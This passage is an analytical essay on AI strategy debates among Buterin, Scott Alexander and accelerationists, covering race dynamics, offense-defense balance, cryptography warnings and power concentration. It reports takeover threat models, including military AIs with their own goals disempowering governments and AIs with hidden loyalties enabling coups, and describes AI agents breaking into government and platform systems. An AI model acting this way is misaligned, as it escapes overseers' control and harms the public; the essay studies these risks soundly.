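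Buterin offered quitting and speaking out as an option for worried employees, but he did not insist that all of them follow SURA. He also offered the gentler options of leaving the field with dignity or doing work entirely for social benefit.

### A bargain or a surrender

In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, concentrate on making one AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. This describes the fallback fairly, but it begins with the race, while Alexander begins by trying to get everyone to stop. A reader could easily mistake Plan C for Alexander's preferred policy. Buterin also makes SURA sound milder by presenting it as advice to employees, when Alexander's definition includes demands on companies and countries.

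EconoTimes again gives differing accounts of Plan C. In one, the leading company halts rival development worldwide, solves alignment in secret and then shares out the gains. Buterin's four steps don't include the halt or the sharing. The halt matters because a company that could stop all its rivals would already have the power he warns about.

Alexander objected to the omission of his first choice. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes his reply. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but says the better side should not surrender if bargaining fails. In one analogy, he says countries should do everything they can to avoid war, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, good people to desert its army, or good manufacturers to stop supplying it.

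Pace offers a different analogy, in which the government of Mexico discovers that drug cartels are raising forces to overthrow it. A group of citizens responds by raising its own force, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too.

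Pace's analogy captures the danger to everyone else better than the Ukraine analogy does, because an AI that goes wrong could kill the people its builders meant to protect, whereas Ukraine's army threatens the invaders. But Pace assumes a Mexican government strong enough to arrest both militias, and no such authority exists for AI. If one did, Alexander could ask it for the mutual pause he already wants, but Buterin would worry about how else it might use its power.

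Trying to bargain first makes Alexander's position much easier to defend. It doesn't fully answer Buterin, because every company can adopt the same rule and decide for itself when bargaining has failed. The Ukrainian comparison also doesn't address what happens if the winner becomes strong enough to rule everyone else, because it is about whether to keep fighting.

### Full speed ahead

Verdon, who runs the company Extropic, rejects the caution that Buterin and Alexander share. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, the original release of their debate, he and Buterin discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration. If nobody can, there is little point in seeking a pause or, as Buterin proposes, choosing defensive inventions to speed up. But governments and donors regularly decide what research to fund, so some steering is clearly possible.

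The case for full speed depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Wiblin told Buterin that the benefits of faster AI far outweigh a risk of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but that speeding up would be "completely crazy" if the risk were one in two. Between 1 and 10 percent, where both men put the risk, he found it really unclear whether reducing it was worth giving up some of those benefits. Buterin compared this to Covid, which he said people argued about because its severity was somewhere between two extremes. If it had been no worse than flu, nobody would have cared, and if it had killed 45 percent of the people it infected, everyone would have agreed to close everything down.

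Many accelerationists also make a political argument that overlaps with Buterin's. According to Wiblin, they fear centralized power even more than AI, so they think an international consortium that monitors computing would make things worse. One alternative is "polytheistic AI", in which every country, and perhaps every company and person, has its own AI. Nobody could take over because so many others would be about as strong. Buterin said this would be better than one central AI under any political theory based on the world before superintelligence.

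He doubts that it would last, and his reason has to do with how AI grows. Suppose one AI is 10 percent more capable than another. If both double in capability every year, the leader stays 10 percent ahead. But if more capable AI also improves itself faster, the gap widens. In a simple model, an AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, *x*:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*²

If the two AIs start at 1 and 1.1, after 0.9 units of time they reach 10 and 110, so a 10 percent lead becomes a lead of 11 to one. A sudden leap would be worse. Buterin imagined that someone who discovered how to multiply computing power by 100 could then find all the other improvements before anyone else and take over everything. Real AI may grow more slowly, but anyone who relies on a balance between many AIs needs a reason to expect that it will.

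Wiblin also argued that the first hugely superhuman AI will probably belong to a major technology company or a government, and that neither is likely to share it with everyone. Acceleration alone could therefore produce the concentration of power that accelerationists fear. Open-weight releases would help only if they came soon enough for others to catch up with the leader.

Buterin told Wiblin that accelerationists who believe in the glory of humanity becoming superintelligent should focus much more on connecting brains to computers. He wants that work to be open source, since he doubts that people want Microsoft, Google or Huawei to upload their minds.

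## The facts on which the disagreement turns

Buterin, Alexander and the accelerationists disagree partly about values, but much of their disagreement is about what will happen. They would probably disagree much less if they knew whether rival AIs will stay about equally strong, whether defenders can keep up with attackers, and who is most likely to seize control. By late 2026 there was some evidence on all three questions.

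### Can many AIs stay roughly level?

If rival AIs remain about equally capable, no owner of one can dictate to the others, and there is less need for a central authority to prevent a takeover. If one AI pulls far ahead, its owner gets unchecked power whether or not anyone planned it, and people can only argue about who the owner should be. Plan C is partly a response to this second possibility.

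Buterin is unsure how fast AI will grow. Steady exponential growth preserves a lead, while faster growth widens it. Wiblin suggested that an AI could get ahead by improving itself in a loop, or by grabbing a lot of computing power and copying itself.

In the simple model where an AI grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, an AI that starts at *x*₀ has this size at time *t*:

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀*t*)

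For example, if two AIs start at 1.1 and 1, they are at about 9.2 and 5 at time 0.8, a ratio of only 1.8, but by time 0.9 the ratio is 11. Just after that, the leader reaches infinity under the formula while the other AI is still at 11. No real machine can do this, so the formula has to fail at some point, but the gap can grow large before it does.

The second AI always reaches a given size about 0.09 units of time after the first, though. If both doubled every year instead, it would always be about seven weeks behind. So if the pace picks up enough, a company can stay the same number of weeks behind its rival and still end up with a small fraction of its power. This matters because people usually measure leads in months. The careful companies in Plan C could also have an overwhelming advantage in power but only a few weeks in which to pause.

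The leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have all been within a few months of each other, according to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026). In November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capability and was three points behind on another. After using the OpenAI model for longer, he wrote in *AI #197* (2026) that it was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, so the indexes may make the two look closer than they are. The companies also have stronger unreleased models, which could hide a large lead.

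The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. A slightly weaker model is good enough for many purposes, but probably not for defending yourself against someone who has the stronger one.

In a March 2024 conversation with Wiblin, Buterin thought that AI progress might be slowing. One of his explanations was that developers had already raised training spending from $100 to a billion dollars, and that nobody could repeat such an increase. Wiblin was surprised, since GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million and a big technology company could afford far more.

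Progress has since sped up. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. It has doubled faster since then.

If growth were faster than exponential, the doubling time would shrink. A shorter doubling time also widens the gap that a short delay creates. With a doubling every seven months, a company three months behind has a time horizon about three quarters as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, its time horizon would be a little over half as long. But a shorter doubling time could reflect a single step up rather than continuing acceleration, and a model that can work for twice as long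 isn't necessarily twice as powerful.

Buterin's worry depends on AI speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, and added that they might not. This guess doesn't measure how much AI helps its developers now.

The growth example is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes each AI grows independently. Companies hire each other's staff, copy each other's methods and train models on each other's outputs, which helps the ones behind catch up. So far this seems to have kept the leading companies level. That may change if the leader keeps its best model to itself and uses it for most of the research.

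Cotra also describes how a balance of power between AIs could fail to protect people if the AIs aren't on their side. She expects every country's military to eventually depend on AI for defense against the others. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries both turned out to have their own goals, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if those goals differed.

### Does defense keep up?

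Buterin's program, d/acc, depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. He wrote in 2025 that when defense is hard, the likely result is a period of "war of all against all" and eventually rule by the strongest. If he is right, spreading AI widely in a world that favors attackers would still lead to tyranny, but more slowly and with more bloodshed, and the case for central control would be much stronger. If defenders can keep up, many people can have powerful AI without needing a central authority to protect them.

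Wei Dai, a cryptographer and computer scientist, thinks AI probably favors attackers. Dai's argument, which Wiblin put to Buterin, is that AI will be a much better scientist than people, so it will cause an explosion of progress in all kinds of fields at once. If one field favors attackers strongly enough, that could cause human extinction or throw the world into chaos, so humanity would have to be lucky in every field. Suppose, for example, that AI opens up ten new fields and each has a 90 percent chance of favoring defenders. If the chances are independent, all ten will favor defenders only about 35 percent of the time.

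Dai gave manipulation as an example. Getting an AI to manipulate someone is a straightforward optimization problem, since it is easy to check whether the person gave in. Teaching an AI to protect people from manipulation seems much harder, because that requires defining which kinds of persuasion are unfair. He also worried about decentralization, because copies of one AI can coordinate so easily that a single organization could run a much larger part of the economy.

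Buterin replied that one field can favor attackers without causing disaster, because strong defenses in other fields can compensate. Cannons made castles obsolete, but he didn't think it was clear that physical warfare favors attackers more today than it did 1,000 years ago. He also said that the final state of technology may be fairly good for defenders but the transition could be rough, because a sudden jump in technology changes what a country can gain by abandoning diplomacy for force. He admitted that nobody knows how much room for error there is.

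His reply works only for some attacks. An AI trying to release a plague may first have to hack a laboratory, so better computer security would help against plagues too. As Buterin told Wiblin, fixing cybersecurity would rule out every disaster scenario that involves an AI hacking things. But if someone already has the virus and a place to release it, perfect software is no help. Warfare isn't a very reassuring example either. Nobody has a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack, and countries have mostly avoided one by threatening to retaliate. Such threats don't work against someone who doesn't mind dying or whom nobody can identify.

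Wiblin suggested a version of Dai's argument that seems more convincing to me than the general one, if we distinguish "machines against machines" from "machines against people".

A programmer who learns of a weakness in software can fix it almost at once, often with the same AI that found it. Nobody can rewrite human beings this way, so if an AI finds a disease that the immune system can't fight, people have to rely on slow and indirect measures such as vaccines.

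Buterin proposed putting machines between people and whatever might attack them. His example was cryptocurrency wallets, the programs people use to hold and send their money. MetaMask blocks known scam websites, and Rabby simulates a payment before it is sent, shows the user what it would do and warns about unfamiliar recipients. He would like AI assistants to offer similar protection for everything people see online. The assistants would have to come from companies whose income depends on keeping users satisfied over the long term, so that they act on the user's behalf, like a defense lawyer.

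This doesn't help against germs, where Buterin thought that both sides advance in jumps. If attackers can only modify Covid, detectors that already look for Covid in sewage have a good chance of catching the result. A new plague would be much harder to spot. Very good air cleaning might limit how fast any airborne disease spreads, but it wouldn't limit what someone could do with advanced nanotechnology. His ultimate defense was for people to upload their minds and keep a backup, but the technology is unlikely to be ready in time.

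Buterin's optimism is easiest to test in software. He told Wiblin that the endgame was "bug-free code, very plausibly", with mathematical proofs that programs have the properties they should. In 2024 that goal felt very far away to him, but he noted that AI can go from no ability to superhuman ability within half a decade.

Part of this has happened, since AI systems can now find a huge range of weaknesses in important software. But programmers are using them in a hurry on code that is already in use, and Cotra wrote in June 2026 that developers have to rely on AI to find and fix the weaknesses fast enough. In November Mowshowitz noted another rise in computer failures, including some where a rushed fix was said to have crashed the system.

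A mathematical proof gives stronger assurance than a search that finds no bugs. Proofs have traditionally been slow to write. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. A proof also covers only the properties someone specified, so a verified program could still send a password to the wrong person. Buterin was right that AI could quickly become good at finding bugs, but most software is still far from bug-free.

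Attackers have made progress too. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI confirmed in September that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI hadn't noticed until researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found out. Another of its agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June, and others hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for open AI models, in July. OpenAI did not intend these breaches and had good reason to prevent them, so a deliberate attacker could presumably have done worse.

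A more serious problem for Buterin emerged on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. American AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They didn't name the algorithms or describe the discoveries.

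The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms meant to withstand a future quantum computer. The agency told them to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the move. The cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

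Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. But a lot of d/acc depends on cryptography. Encryption, digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs are central to Buterin's plans for cyberdefense. His emergency brake relies on chips that run only with fresh signatures from three international bodies, so anyone who could forge those signatures could keep the hardware running.

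Cryptography is easier to repair than the human body because developers can replace a weak algorithm. But they have to replace it everywhere, including in old devices, and a new algorithm can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The chips for the emergency brake would need a way to change their signature scheme after they were sold, and attackers would try to exploit it.

The companies did tell defenders first, much as Buterin hoped people would do with bugs. But they could do so only because nobody else had made the discoveries, or at least nobody else had used them. Mowshowitz, writing about the announcement, warned that some new AI capabilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead. This is an argument for the kind of concentration that Buterin opposes.

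The episode also involved the kind of secrecy he complained about at OpenAI. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. NIST, the agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, published one brief statement on 3 December without technical details, so everyone else had to guess. Some people confused the undisclosed discoveries with lattice cryptography research that Anthropic had published on 30 November, and Soghoian advised keeping the two apart. Secrecy may well be right for a few months while people update their systems, but it means a few companies and officials decide how much danger everyone else is in.

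### A government or a company?

Buterin warned about both governments and companies but did not compare the dangers they pose. If governments are the greater danger, giving one of them control of AI makes little sense, and a careful company in the lead looks better. If companies are the greater danger, people need a government strong enough to stop them.

The most explicit estimates come from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It estimates a 23 percent chance, roughly, that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Heads of government, alone or with partners, account for more than half of that risk. In the two most likely routes, either an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a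 top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Anyone who sees a 50 percent chance that both are true would put these scenarios at about 11 or 12 percent. The 23 percent therefore can't be compared directly with Buterin's 8 or 9 percent for a terrible outcome from AI, which had no such conditions. The essay describes its numbers, which have wide ranges, as a mixture of gut estimates and the results of a simple model based on other gut estimates. The limit of 25 people is also stricter than Buterin's idea of concentrated power, which would include a ruling elite of 500.

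Company leaders get a lower figure mainly because their own government can notice that a company is growing too strong and has the power to intervene. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* similarly argues that a private company is less likely than a government project or an international consortium to become a world government in practice, because the company's government starts with far more military and police power and can monitor it. Both arguments come from Forethought, so they aren't independent support.

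The argument is strong as long as people hold the weapons, but weaker if the government's soldiers and officials are AIs that the company trained. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI workers who are loyal only to the head of an institution, AI with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. The first seems more useful to a president and the second to a company, which could hide a loyalty to its own leaders in the systems it sells to the army. A government might then find that its means of stopping the company didn't work.

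Forethought's argument also depends on an attentive government, and events in 2026 make this doubtful. OpenAI did not notice that its agents had been on two federal websites. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August about the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" agreement at the White House. It recommends internal controls during training, a team to prevent unintended intrusions and an outside auditor. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that each company's own board would receive the auditor's reports. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the agreement. Trump called the document "a form of protection" and saw "tremendous self-policing" among the companies.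 He said that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to set up a standards body of their own.

The American government left the companies to supervise themselves, at least in that agreement. That doesn't show that it lacks power over them, because it can send the FBI and could quickly reverse that decision. Trump also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but didn't say who would be on it or what it could do. But a company that grows powerful while supervision is light may be harder to stop later.

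In the December statement, the NSA and the other agencies described an "unprecedented level of partnership and collaboration" between the administration and the leading AI companies. They were bringing AI developers together with cloud providers, chipmakers and the companies that run critical infrastructure, to protect computer systems from criminals and hostile states that use AI. This is a sensible response to weak encryption, and it isn't evidence that anyone plans a coup. But it brings together the two parties in Forethought's second large route, in which a democratic leader and an AI company seize power together and neither has to overcome the other's opposition.
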